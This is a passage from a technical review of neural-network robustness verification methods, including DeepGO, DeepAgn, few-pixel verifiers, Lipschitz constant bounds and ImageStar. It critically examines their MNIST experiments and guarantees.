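Ruan and colleagues calculate from average running times that DeepGO is 36 times faster than SHERLOCK. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the two largest networks. On the other four, SHERLOCK takes about 30 seconds in total and DeepGO takes 13.5, so DeepGO is roughly twice as fast. Ruan and colleagues also report that DeepGO is nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex, but they compare Reluplex's average over the two networks it finished with DeepGO's average over all six. On those two networks alone, DeepGO is almost 700 times faster.

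These factors do not come from a controlled comparison. Ruan and colleagues ran only DeepGO, on a notebook with 16 GB of memory, and copied the other times from Dutta and colleagues, who had timed these six networks on a MacBook Pro with 3 cores and 8 GB of memory. The hardware may therefore have favoured DeepGO. Ruan and colleagues say the copied times came from a workstation with 23 cores, much more powerful than their notebook, but Dutta and colleagues used that workstation for a different experiment, on randomly generated networks.

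The tasks differed as well. Ruan and colleagues trained their own six networks on the data of Dutta and colleagues, and let both inputs range from 0 to 10 instead of from −1 to 1. They give 0.01 as the tolerance for both SHERLOCK and Reluplex, but SHERLOCK worked to 0.001. The trend in the table is still informative, because SHERLOCK takes about 250 times as long for 1,000 units in one layer as for 100, while DeepGO's times show no such growth.

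The comparison has little bearing on images, because a network with two inputs needs only two nested searches. At ten points per search, that takes a hundred runs of the network, compared with a hundred million for eight pixels. SHERLOCK, by contrast, can handle many varying pixels. Dutta and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, letting a block of 50 pixels vary in an image of a 5. SHERLOCK computed that the logit for 5 stays above 9.6 and that no other logit exceeds 5.71, so the network classifies the image as a 5 for every permitted variation. A nested search over 50 pixels, at ten points per search, would take $10^{50}$ runs.

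## DeepGO's experiment on seven MNIST networks

Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on seven convolutional MNIST networks. They let eight pixels of a digit vary at a time and computed how far each network's confidence could fall. The networks, DNN-1 to DNN-7, have between 5 and 19 layers, whereas published tests of competing tools had used networks with at most 6. Their layers include ReLU, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and normalization (which rescales the values passing through). The networks classify between 95 and 99 percent of the test images correctly.

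Ruan and colleagues reduced the images from the usual 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14 so that the deeper networks would tend to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. They then picked 20 images at random, two of each digit, and chose four features by hand. Each feature is a group of eight pixels, about 4 percent of the reduced image, covering the same area as 32 pixels at full resolution. DeepGO computed the reachable interval of the confidence, with a tolerance of 0.05, for every combination of network, feature and image, for a total of 560 analyses.

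Ruan and colleagues give no running times for these intervals. The plain nested search needs more than a day for each end of an interval, so it would take about three and a half years to compute all 1,120 ends. The actual search must have used far fewer evaluations or much faster ones, but the paper doesn't report how many it used either.

### A 0 that keeps its class

The most detailed example is a 0 that DNN-1, the shallowest network, recognises with 99.95% confidence. When the eight pixels of Feature-4 were allowed to vary, DeepGO computed a reachable confidence interval of [74.36%, 99.98%]. The logit of the 0 is 11.806 for the original image and ranges from 7.007 to 13.403 as those pixels vary.

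If 74.36 percent really is a lower bound, the other nine digits share at most 25.64 percent, so each of them trails the 0 by at least $0.7436-0.2564=0.4872$ on every image in the box. That meets DeepGO's safety criterion with a wide gap. (The formula for this criterion also compares the original class with itself, which always gives a difference of zero. A numerical search needs to leave that comparison out, or it has no room for error even in a clear case like this one.)

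The logit interval alone could not have shown this, because a logit of 7.007 for the 0 is enough only if the other logits stay lower, and the interval contains no information about them. Under softmax, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ equals the logit of the 0 minus a combined score for the other nine digits, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their logits. That difference falls by 6.5, from about 7.6 at the original image to about 1.1 at the lowest confidence. The logit of the 0 can account for at most 4.8 of the fall, so the rest must come from a rise in the other digits' combined score.

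### The tolerance of the certificate

The 74.36 percent confidence is for an image that Ruan and colleagues print next to the original, so the true lowest confidence is at most 74.36 percent. How much lower it could be depends on what the tolerance of 0.05 refers to.

If it limits the error of the final result, as the conference version defines it, the certified lower bound is $0.7436-0.05=0.6936$. This is still above one half, so the class is safe, but it falls just short of a 70 percent threshold.

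But if each of the eight nested levels of the search stops with an error of up to 0.05, the errors can add up to 0.4 and the guaranteed confidence falls to 34.36 percent. The other nine digits could then share as much as 65.64 percent, and one of them might score higher than the 0. The lower bound therefore no longer proves that the network still classifies the image as a 0, although it may well do so.

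Ruan and colleagues state only that ε = 0.05 in their experiments, which fits either reading. A tolerance of 0.03 at each of the eight levels would have removed the doubt, because the argument holds for this image as long as the total error stays below 0.2436. Under either reading, the argument also requires that the search used a valid Lipschitz constant.

### A 9 that most of the networks lose

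In another example, Ruan and colleagues compared the seven networks on the same image of a 9, varying only the pixels in Feature-3. DNN-4 and DNN-6 classify every image in the resulting box as a 9. Each of the other five networks misclassifies at least one as an 8.

DNN-4 has a reachable interval of [94.2%, 100%]. Its certificate is stronger than the one for the 0 because it holds under either reading of the tolerance. Subtracting 0.05 from the lower bound leaves 89.2 percent, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 54.2 percent, which is still enough to keep the classification unchanged.

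DNN-7, the deepest network, has an interval of [1.8%, 100%], so changing the same eight pixels can move its confidence that the digit is a 9 from near zero to near certainty. At 1.8%, the network must classify the image as another digit, since the most likely of the ten digits always has at least 10%. This result does not depend on the tolerance or the Lipschitz constant, because it comes from an actual image.

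The lower end of the interval also measures how badly a network can fail, which a verdict of "unsafe" does not. Ruan and colleagues suggest retraining on the images with the lowest confidence. They cite Kolter and Wong for the claim that such images improve robustness more than ordinary adversarial examples do, but did not test this claim on their own networks.

### Comparing networks and features

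No network is safe on every feature across all 20 images. Ruan and colleagues find DNN-6 the safest and DNN-1, DNN-2 and DNN-3 less safe. Ranking the networks by reachability diameter, the highest confidence minus the lowest, gives a similar result. DNN-5 and DNN-6 have the smallest diameters, and the same three networks have larger ones. Feature-1 and Feature-2 are consistently easier to disturb than Feature-3 and Feature-4 across the networks.

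The DeepGO paper concludes that networks with well-chosen layers are safer than very shallow or very deep ones, but the evidence is thin. The three networks it singles out as less safe do not include DNN-7, the deepest. The networks also differ in their types of layers, so depth is not the only possible cause of the differences in safety. The experiment used small images to make deep networks overfit, so a weakness of the deep networks might not appear at full resolution.

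The small number of images also limits the experiment. With 20 images, the share of safe ones for a given network and feature moves in steps of 5 percentage points, and a network that fails on one digit in ten would still pass all 20 with a probability of about 12 percent. Comparing two networks on the same images helps somewhat, because both face the same difficulty. But if two equally good networks disagreed on five images, one or the other would be the safe one on all five with a probability of 1 in 16. Seven networks form 21 pairs, which gives such a split more chances to occur.

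Pooling the features gives 80 analyses per network, and pooling the networks gives 140 per feature. These analyses all use the same 20 digits, so they provide less information than analyses of 80 or 140 separate images would.

Each diameter is also uncertain, because both ends of its interval can be off by the tolerance. Even on the milder reading, two diameters less than 0.1 apart cannot be ranked with certainty. DNN-4's diameter on the 9 is only 0.058.

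The experiment supports the conclusion that the choice of network can greatly affect the result for a single digit, as the 9 shows, and that averages are poor predictors of individual cases. DNN-5 has one of the smallest typical diameters of the seven networks, yet it fails on the 9.

### Why the choice of pixels matters

The difference between the features raises an obvious objection, which is that Ruan and colleagues picked them by hand. A certificate for Feature-4 is just as valid for having a hand-picked feature, but it covers those eight pixels only. A reduced image has 196 pixels, and

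$$\binom{196}{8}\approx4.7\times10^{13}$$

groups of eight. The experiment covers four of them. At one second per group, checking all of them for one image would take about 1.5 million years.

The example network shows how misleading a single choice can be. Its centre pixel is a hand-picked choice too, and with only that pixel free, the confidence in A never falls below 0.731. Now let each of the nine pixels vary on its own between 0 and 1, starting from the same image of two dots:

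| free pixel | lowest margin of A | lowest confidence in A (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| any in the top row, middle left or lower right | 3 | 0.952 |
| centre or middle right | 1 | 0.731 |
| lower left or lower middle | −1 | 0.268 |

Two of the nine pixels can each change the class on their own. Filling the lower-left corner or erasing the lower dot reduces the lower-left unit from 2 to 0. Logit A is twice that unit, so it drops from 4 to 0, below logit B, which stays at 1. An analyst who tested only the centre pixel would get a correct certificate but would not discover this fragility.

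The three DeepGO authors addressed the choice of pixels themselves in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), written with three others. They measure the distance between two images by the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each pixel differs. They use this measure to evaluate robustness over a whole set of test images instead of a single one, and tested their tool on 15 networks, eight of them trained on MNIST.

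### Verifying every choice of a few pixels

Few-pixel verifiers go further. Given an image and a budget $t$, they try to prove that the network keeps the same class when an attacker may pick any $t$ pixels and give them any shades. An MNIST image at full resolution has about $1.6\times10^{10}$ groups of four pixels, $2.4\times10^{12}$ groups of five and $3.2\times10^{14}$ groups of six, which is too many to check separately.

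Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a way around this at the software conference SPLASH (2023). Their tool, Calzone, relies on the fact that a certificate for a large group of pixels also covers every smaller group inside it. (The certificate for eight pixels in DeepGO's experiment, for instance, also covers the 70 groups of four among them.) Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, describe the procedure as follows:

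1. Choose a covering design, a collection of larger groups called blocks, such that every group of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one block.
2. Free all the pixels of a block at once and let a fast, incomplete verifier try to prove that the network keeps the class. If it succeeds, every group of $t$ pixels inside the block is settled.
3. If it fails, cover that block with smaller blocks and try again.
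4. If a block has only $t$ pixels left and the fast verifier still fails, hand it to an exact solver, which uses the mixed integer formulation of Tjeng and colleagues.

If the budget is two of the four pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} together contain all six pairs, so three proofs can replace six. The savings are much larger with hundreds of pixels.

A larger block covers more groups, but a network is less likely to keep the class when more pixels change together. Calzone therefore tests sample blocks of each size, estimates how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and computes the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected total time. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues then built CoVerD (*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, 2024), which allows blocks of different sizes within one covering and chooses between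 candidate coverings by predicting how their block sizes will be distributed.

In step 2, both tools try to prove more than they need to. If a block has 50 pixels and the budget is five, the fast verifier has to prove that the class survives even when all 50 pixels change, which no permitted attack can do. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, removed most of this excess. Fast verifiers bound each unit of the network by linear functions of the pixels. To find the lowest value of a linear function when at most $t$ pixels change, it is enough to work out how far each pixel alone could lower it, then subtract the $t$ largest amounts from its value on the original image.

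The lower-left unit of the example network is such a function before ReLU:

$$\text{middle left}-\text{centre}-2\cdot\text{lower left}+2\cdot\text{lower middle}.$$

The unit's value for the original image is 2. The lower-left and lower-middle pixels can each lower it by 2, the centre pixel by 1, and the middle-left pixel, which is already 0, not at all. The unit therefore cannot fall below 0 if only one pixel may change, or below −2 if two may change. A method that lets all the pixels change at once gives a lower bound of −3, regardless of the limit on the number of changed pixels.

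The set of images with at most $t$ changed pixels is not convex, because a blend of two such images may have more than $t$ changed pixels. Fast verifiers normally work with convex sets, so Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen determined the smallest convex set that contains all the permitted images. It consists of the images in the box for which the changes, each measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, add up to at most $t$. A linear function has the same lowest value on this larger set as on the permitted images, so using the convex set loses no precision at this point.

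The tighter bound requires both the box and the condition on the sum. When there are many pixels, the sum condition alone defines a region with almost the same volume, but its bound is $t$ times the largest single contribution. For three changed pixels in the example, that would lower the unit by 6 instead of $2+2+1=5$. The tighter calculation made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

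### How many digits few-pixel verifiers can certify

FocusBranch, the tool of Deng and colleagues, drops the requirement that a block contain all the changed pixels. With a budget of four, for example, it can consider all attacks in which at least two of the changed pixels are in the block {1, 3, 7, 8} and the other two are anywhere. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, the tool either covers the block with smaller ones or requires one more changed pixel to be in it. Sometimes a single calculation without any such requirement settles every block at once. The tool uses the exact solver only when all the pixels in the block are fixed.

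Deng and colleagues tested it on 100 full-size MNIST images for each of three convolutional networks, called bcv1, bcv2 and bcv3, with 3,604 to 4,504 neurons. Before verification they ran an attack to sort out images that already had a known adversarial example within the budget. From their counts, the images that each network classifies correctly divide into those with a certificate, those with a known failure and the rest:

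| pixels that may change | bcv1: certified / known failure / rest | bcv2 | bcv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 / 11 / 0 | 84 / 10 / 0 | 90 / 9 / 0 |
| 4 | 81 / 17 / 0 | 74 / 20 / 0 | 85 / 14 / 0 |
| 5 | 69 / 25 / 4 | 67 / 27 / 0 | 72 / 23 / 4 |
| 6 | 49 / 34 / 15 | 55 / 32 / 7 | 41 / 31 / 27 |

For three and four pixels, every image has either a proof or a counterexample. An attacker who can choose which three of the 784 pixels to change can fool these networks on about one digit in ten. With six pixels, the share of known failures rises to about a third, and many cases still have no certificate after the 30-minute time limit.

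The successful proofs took 8 to 13 seconds on average when three pixels could change and 2 to 7 minutes when six could, on a server with four H100 graphics processors. On a much larger MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, the tool certified eight of nine images against changes to three pixels, taking an average of 13 minutes each.

On the three smaller networks together, FocusBranch certified 145 images at six pixels, compared with 59 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. Part of this lead comes from processing many cases in parallel. Deng and colleagues explain that FocusBranch relies on this for its gains on convolutional networks, where it mostly cannot use its new way of dividing the problem. CoVerD also had much less time per image than the five hours allowed in its original evaluation.

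These certificates apply to the class only, whereas DeepGO's interval for the 0 limits the confidence itself, for one fixed choice of pixels.

The number of pixel groups would not rule out using such a tool in DeepGO's setting, where any eight pixels of a 14 by 14 image are free. There are $4.7\times10^{13}$ groups, which is between the numbers for five and six pixels at full resolution. The more likely obstacle is that most digits would have no certificate to find. Eight pixels of the reduced image cover as much area as 32 original pixels, and changing six original pixels is already enough to fool the networks in the table on about a third of the digits.

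## DeepAgn and the problem of an estimated Lipschitz constant

DeepGO's lower bounds hold only if $K$ is valid, but both DeepGO and DeepAgn estimate $K$ from the network's answers. If $s_0<s_1<\dots<s_n$ are the pixel values evaluated so far, they set

$$K=\eta\,\max_{j}\left|\frac{c(s_j)-c(s_{j-1})}{s_j-s_{j-1}}\right|,\qquad \eta>1.$$

Ruan and colleagues introduced this rule to speed up the search. The slope between two evaluated points is the curve's average slope between them, so the largest observed slope cannot exceed the curve's steepest slope and is usually smaller. The factor η is meant to make up the difference, but the method does not determine how large η must be.

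In the example network, the first two evaluations give confidences of 0.953 and 0.731, a slope of about 0.22. With η = 1.2, $K$ becomes 0.266, about a third of the true value of 0.786. The resulting lower bound of 0.709 is within 0.05 of the lowest confidence found, so the search stops and reports that the confidence stays above 0.70. This is true, but the calculation does not prove it because $K$ is too small. With η = 1.5, the search evaluates a third point at $p\approx0.833$, finds a slope of 0.660 between that point and $p=1$, and raises $K$ to 0.990, which is valid because it exceeds 0.786.

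Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate does not invalidate the result. As the number of evaluations grows, the largest observed slope approaches the steepest slope of the curve, and multiplying by η puts $K$ above it. Zhang and colleagues make the same claim for DeepAgn. But a search stops after finitely many evaluations, sometimes after two, and the limit does not guarantee that $K$ is large enough when the search stops. The argument also assumes that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole range, but if $K$ is too small, the search can skip the region that would have corrected it.

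### A dip that the search never finds

Suppose the confidence falls in a straight line from 0.99 at $p=0$ to 0.95 at $p=1$, except for a dip between 0.25 and 0.35, where it drops to 0.2 at $p=0.3$ and rises again. The search evaluates the two ends first. The slope between them is 0.04, so η = 1.5 gives $K=0.06$ and a lower bound of

$$\frac{0.99+0.95}{2}-\frac{0.06\cdot1}{2}=0.94.$$

The lowest confidence found is 0.95. The difference of 0.01 is within the tolerance of 0.05, so the search stops after two evaluations and reports a minimum of about 0.95, although the true minimum is 0.2.

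On the left side of the dip, the confidence falls by 0.78 over a distance of 0.05, so the true constant is 15.6, which is 260 times the estimate. A larger η would not have helped much, because any value up to 3.5 still ends the search after two evaluations, and η would have to be at least 390 to make the first estimate valid.

A smaller tolerance doesn't help either. If the search continues with η = 1.5, it evaluates $p\approx0.833$ and $p\approx0.694$, and then points closer and closer to $p=1$. These points all lie on the straight line, so $K$ stays at 0.06, and the supposed lower bound between 0 and 0.694 is about 0.955. That is higher than the 0.95 already found at $p=1$, so the search never returns to this interval, however small the tolerance. The claim about the limit is therefore false for this curve.

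With a valid $K$ of 15.6, the same search would find the dip. As long as every confidence it has evaluated is 0.95 or more, it cannot stop until neighbouring points around the dip are within about 0.01 of each other. The dip is ten times as wide as that, so some of those points would fall inside it.

This dip spans 26 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, so it is not especially narrow, and three ReLU units are enough to put a dip of this shape into a network's margin. With eight free pixels, a dip that takes up a tenth of each pixel's range fills only one part in $10^8$ of the box. How often trained MNIST networks have such dips is an empirical question, but a certificate is not supposed to depend on the answer.

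### Why queries alone cannot certify

Any rule that estimates $K$ from queries alone has the same difficulty. Suppose a tool queries a network a thousand times, with no other information about it, and certifies a confidence of at least 0.9. A second network could give the same answers to those queries but have a confidence of 0.1 for some other image in the box. Even if the tool chose each query based on earlier answers, it would make the same queries to the second network and issue the same certificate, which would be false. Random queries might find the dip in confidence, but the probability of finding it can be arbitrarily small if the dip is narrow enough.

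Knowing a valid $K$ beforehand rules out this possibility, because the second network would need a steeper slope than $K$ allows. Knowing only that the network has some Lipschitz constant is not enough, since the second network also has one, though it is larger. Other prior knowledge can also suffice, such as knowing that the confidence only falls as a pixel gets darker. Without such knowledge or a test of every storable image, finitely many queries cannot certify the network's confidence.

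Any analyser that only queries the network has this limitation, including SORA, which Xu, Wang and colleagues present as a scalable black-box method for very deep networks.

### What DeepAgn adds to DeepGO

Zhang and colleagues designed DeepAgn for networks whose weights and layers the analyst cannot see. It needs only the confidences that the network returns.

The DeepAgn paper also extends the theory to recurrent networks, which read an input piece by piece and carry information from one step to the next. For an input of fixed length, the loop unrolls into a feedforward network with a copy of the recurrent layer for each step. Where a connection skips a layer, the proof inserts dummy units that pass the value on unchanged. Every layer of the unrolled network then has a Lipschitz constant, so the whole network has one too. This proves that a valid $K$ exists but doesn't give its value, and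 computing one from the layers would require the weights.

DeepAgn also searches for the largest safe radius, the furthest the chosen pixels can move from their original values before the network changes its answer for some image. It starts with one safe radius and one unsafe radius, analyses the radius halfway between them, and repeats this on the half where safe changes to unsafe. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. An analyst can use the same procedure for a confidence threshold. In the example network, with a threshold of 0.75, the rounds would test radii of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, closing in on 0.975.

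Zhang and colleagues illustrate the end point as the radius where the confidence intervals of the original class and a competing class meet. With more than two classes, this criterion is conservative, because the lowest confidence in the original class and the highest confidence in the competing class may occur at different images.

Underestimating $K$ is dangerous because the search can then certify a radius that is too large. For the curve with the dip and a threshold of 0.85, the safe radius around $p=0$ is about 0.26, but with $K=0.06$ the search would accept the entire range up to 1.

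### DeepAgn's experiments on images

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues tested recurrent networks that read each digit as a sequence of frames. Some were plain recurrent networks (RNNs) and others were LSTMs, a type with additional units that control what the network remembers. They compared DeepAgn's average safe radius with the average change needed by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based attack, and with the radius from POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks:

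| network | attack succeeds at | DeepAgn's safe radius | POPQORN's safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.842 | 0.619 | 0.018 |
| RNN, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.843 | 0.523 | 0.020 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.621 | 0.322 | 0.008 |
| LSTM, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.713 | 0.402 | 0.019 |

Zhang and colleagues count DeepAgn's larger safe radius as a success, but that radius is only an estimate of where the first failure occurs. POPQORN encloses the network's curved functions between planes to prove that no image within its radius changes the class. If both tools and the attack vary the same pixels, the true average radius for the second network lies between 0.020 and 0.843. DeepAgn's 0.523 is in that range, but the range is too wide to confirm that the estimate is accurate.

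The paper's main text does not state how many pixels varied in this comparison. If DeepAgn varied only a few pixels and POPQORN varied all of them, DeepAgn's radius would be larger even with both tools perfectly accurate. DeepAgn could not have varied all the pixels of a digit, because it uses a nested search.

In a second series of tests, with 64 hidden units and longer sequences, DeepAgn took 254 seconds for an RNN with 4 frames and 314 seconds for one with 56. For LSTMs the time rose from 251 to 492 seconds. POPQORN returned no result for RNNs with 28 or 56 frames. With 14 frames, it proved a radius of 0.234 in 12 seconds, while DeepAgn estimated 0.325 in 228 seconds. An analyst who needs a guarantee would lose little by using POPQORN's smaller radius in that case. For LSTMs, POPQORN's radii were far smaller, between 0.0004 and 0.031, and it took slightly longer than DeepAgn.

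Zhang and colleagues also set $K$ by hand to test its effect on the result. They report that $K=0.1$ "gives a false safe radius", whereas values of 1 and above gave the exact radius but took more iterations as $K$ grew. This confirms on a real network that the radius can be wrong when $K$ is too small. They could recognise the error because they also had results for larger values, which an analyst who runs the tool once with one estimated $K$ would not have.

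Zhang and colleagues also let six pixels vary in scanned images of words, which a network with convolutional and LSTM layers converts into text. In one image, the smallest change they found turns an R into a B, with confidences of 49.10 and 49.12 percent for the two letters. In another, it turns an L into an I, with 25.96 and 25.97 percent. These images prove that the network can fail, and the nearly equal confidences show that the images lie just past the point where the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues also claim that no smaller change would be enough, but this claim depends on $K$.

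With seven of the 8,000 values in a recording free to vary, DeepAgn gives 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius for an audio classifier, but also describes the network as safe at 0.2. Either at least one of these statements is wrong, or they refer to different tests.

### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers had already argued about sampled Lipschitz constants in 2018, over a robustness score called CLEVER. CLEVER measures the network's gradient, its local slope in all pixel directions, at many random images near the original. It then uses a statistical model of extreme values to estimate the Lipschitz constant of the margin from the largest gradients. The estimated safe radius is the margin at the original image divided by this constant. For example, a margin of 3 and a constant of 4 give a radius of 0.75.

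Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of the network that rounds every pixel to one of 255 steps. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so random samples almost certainly yield an estimated Lipschitz constant of zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Because a staircase has no Lipschitz constant, which would put it outside CLEVER's scope, Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. Narrowing the ramps makes it less likely that any sample lands on one. The network behaves almost exactly as before, because the staircase only rounds pixels to the precision of an ordinary image file.

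Goodfellow added that numerical rounding can have the same effect. If a sigmoid unit is close to 0 or 1, its computed gradient may be exactly zero, and the score is then too high without any warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) defended the method in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They compute the gradient as if the staircase left the image unchanged, which it nearly does. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs and a 121-layer network, using a coarse staircase that reduced the colour depth from 8 bits to 3. The average score against the second most likely class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the staircase did not inflate it. They answered the point about saturated units by saying that CLEVER uses logits and so avoids the flat parts of the softmax.

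Their reply deals with the staircase but not with the general objection. They also proposed a version for smooth networks that uses a bound on the curvature instead of the slope, but they estimate the curvature by sampling too. Either version would need a proven bound to provide a certificate.

The reply does little to help DeepAgn. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a tool for people who know how the network processes its input, and they exclude the black-box setting in which DeepAgn works, where slopes come from differences between outputs. Goodfellow's staircase would probably mislead DeepAgn less than it misleads CLEVER, since most of the points DeepAgn compares are many steps apart, but the dip does mislead it.

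Saturation is a more practical concern, because DeepAgn uses confidences rather than logits. If the margin of a two-class network falls from 20 to 10 between two images, the confidence changes by less than 0.00005, so the estimated $K$ is tiny even though the margin has halved. If the network returns enough decimal places, an analyst can partly avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio of two confidences, which equals the difference between their logits, but the resulting $K$ would still be an estimate.

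### Constants computed from the weights

The weights determine the slope at every image, including images that nobody tests. In the example network, logit A changes by at most 2 for each unit of $p$. Each of the two upper units changes by at most 2, so logit B changes by at most 4. The margin therefore changes by at most 6, and since the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, the confidence has the constant

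$$K=6\cdot\tfrac14=1.5.$$

This is sound but nearly twice the steepest slope of 0.786. The calculation ignores the fact that the upper units change in opposite directions. Keeping track of the signs gives a margin slope between −4 and 0 for all $p$ in the box, so the constant for the margin is 4 and $K$ falls to 1:

| how the analyst obtains $K$ | $K$ | evaluations needed to certify 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
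| product of layer norms | 1.94 | 11 |
| sum of the largest changes | 1.5 | 7 |
| exact slope of the margin, times 1/4 | 1 | 5 |

In a nested search, the extra evaluations multiply across the levels. If doubling $K$ doubles the evaluations at each of eight levels, the total grows by a factor of 256. This is why an estimated $K$ is appealing and why tighter proven constants matter for certificates of this kind.

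*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants for networks with piecewise linear units. It first bounds the slope from above by letting each unstable unit take any of its possible slopes independently. It then splits the input region according to the state of one unit at a time and recomputes the bound for each part, always splitting the part with the highest bound next. Where no unstable units remain, the network is linear and its slope is exact. In the example network, the first bound is already exact, and splitting at $p=0.5$ confirms it with slopes of 0 on one side and −4 on the other. Stopping the method early still gives a valid upper bound.

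Restricting the region to a small box lowers the Lipschitz constant and makes it faster to compute. For a network trained on wine-quality data, with two hidden layers of 24 units and a sorting operation in place of ReLU, the exact constant over all inputs was 4.23 and took about six minutes to compute. In a box where each input could vary between −0.1 and 0.1, it was 3.32 and took five seconds. The computation for a ReLU network of the same size had not finished after 12 hours. Splittgerber expects that the method could handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure, so it probably can't handle DeepGO's MNIST networks yet.

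Splittgerber also samples slopes, but uses them only as a lower bound on the constant, since sampling can only give a lower bound. For the wine network, the steepest slope at five million grid points was 1.629, so η would have to be about 2.6 to reach the true constant. Part of that gap may come from regions outside the grid.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, give up exactness to handle deeper networks. Their method works through the layers in order:

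1. Run the image at the centre of the region through the network to get the value of every unit.
2. Bound how fast each unit in the current layer can change. Multiplied by the radius of the region, this gives a range for the unit's value.
3. Use the range to limit the slope of the activation function. A ReLU unit that stays positive has slope 1, one that stays negative has slope 0, and an unstable one can have any slope in between.
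4. Carry these limits into a small optimisation problem, whose solution provides the bounds for the next layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that their final constant is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They note that constants from automatic differentiation at individual points are useful in practice but, unlike theirs, are not strict upper bounds. As the region shrinks, their constant approaches the exact slope at the region's centre.

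Such a proof holds only if the solver has solved the optimisation problem correctly. On one small ReLU network, Splittgerber found that LipSDP, a widely used method that also relies on a solver, returned 5,895 when the true constant was 10,802. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check after each step whether the solution satisfies the required condition and, if it does not, switch to a formula that needs no solver.

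To use either method for a confidence certificate on MNIST, an analyst would treat the fixed pixels as constants, so that the network has only the eight free pixels as inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani's method needs a ball as its region, and one with a radius of 1.42 around the point where all eight pixels are 0.5 contains the whole box. The analyst would then bound the Lipschitz constant of each of the nine margins. If $p_i$ is the probability of competing class $i$ and $m_i$ the margin over it, a small change in the margins changes the confidence by

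$$dc=c\sum_i p_i\,dm_i.$$

The competing probabilities add up to $1-c$, and $c(1-c)$ is at most 1/4, so a quarter of the largest margin constant is a valid $K$ for the confidence.

With that $K$ in place of the estimate, the 74.36 percent that DeepGO computed for the 0 would depend only on the tolerance, not on which images the search sampled. A search would still be necessary. The original image has a confidence of 99.95 percent, and the farthest corner of the box can be up to $\sqrt8\approx2.83$ away, so certifying 70 percent from that image alone would require a $K$ of at most about 0.106. The image with 74.36 percent shows that $K$ may have to be as high as 0.09, which leaves little room for overestimation.

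## ImageStar: passing a whole set of images through the network

DeepGO and DeepAgn run the network on one image at a time and need a Lipschitz constant to cover the images in between. The other way to obtain a reachable interval is to pass the whole set of images through the network at once. This method represents the box of images in a compact form, computes the set of values the first layer can produce from it, passes that set to the second layer, and continues up to the logits. The calculation uses the weights directly and covers every image in the box, so it needs neither samples nor an estimated Lipschitz constant. How much precision it loses depends on how the sets are represented.

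### Interval arithmetic

The simplest description gives each unit its own range. This is interval bound propagation, which guarantees the example network a margin of only 0 and hence a confidence of only 0.5. It puts logit A in $[2,4]$ and logit B in $[0,2]$, so the full range for the margin is

$$[2-2,\;4-0]=[0,4],$$

although its true range is $[1,3]$.

The upper end is also unreachable, because a margin of 4 would require the value of logit A at $p=0$ and the value of logit B at $p=0.5$. To get a tighter range, a method has to track how all the units depend on the same pixel.

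### The definition of an ImageStar

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, keep this information with a description that has three parts:

- an anchor image $c$
- generator images $v_1,\dots,v_m$, each of which is a direction in which the image can change
- linear constraints on the amounts $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ of these changes

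The ImageStar is the set of all images

$$x=c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m\quad\text{with}\quad C\alpha\le d,$$

where the matrix $C$ and the vector $d$ contain the constraints. In the example network, the anchor is the original image of two dots. The only generator has a 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else, and the constraints are $0\le\alpha\le1$, so $\alpha$ is simply the shade $p$. A DeepGO box needs eight generators, one per free pixel, and sixteen constraints.

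The format can also describe sets that are not boxes. An extra constraint could limit the total change of the eight pixels. A single generator can also change many pixels together, for example to move a photograph towards an adversarial version of it.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) also uses generators for uncertain weights. It lets every weight in one layer of an MNIST network be off by up to 0.2 percent of the layer's weight range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. For one layer, it proved that 69 of 100 test images keep their class, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

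### Layers that need no approximation

Convolution is linear, so convolving a combination of images gives the same combination of the convolved images:

$$\mathrm{conv}\Big(c+\sum_i\alpha_iv_i\Big)=\mathrm{conv}(c)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,\mathrm{conv}_0(v_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{conv}_0$ is the convolution without its bias, which must be added only once. The result is another ImageStar with a new anchor, new generators and the old constraints. It contains exactly the outputs that the layer can produce from the input set. The same argument applies to average pooling, fully connected layers and batch normalization, which after training only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed numbers. With eight free pixels, such a layer takes nine ordinary passes, one for the anchor and eight for the generators.

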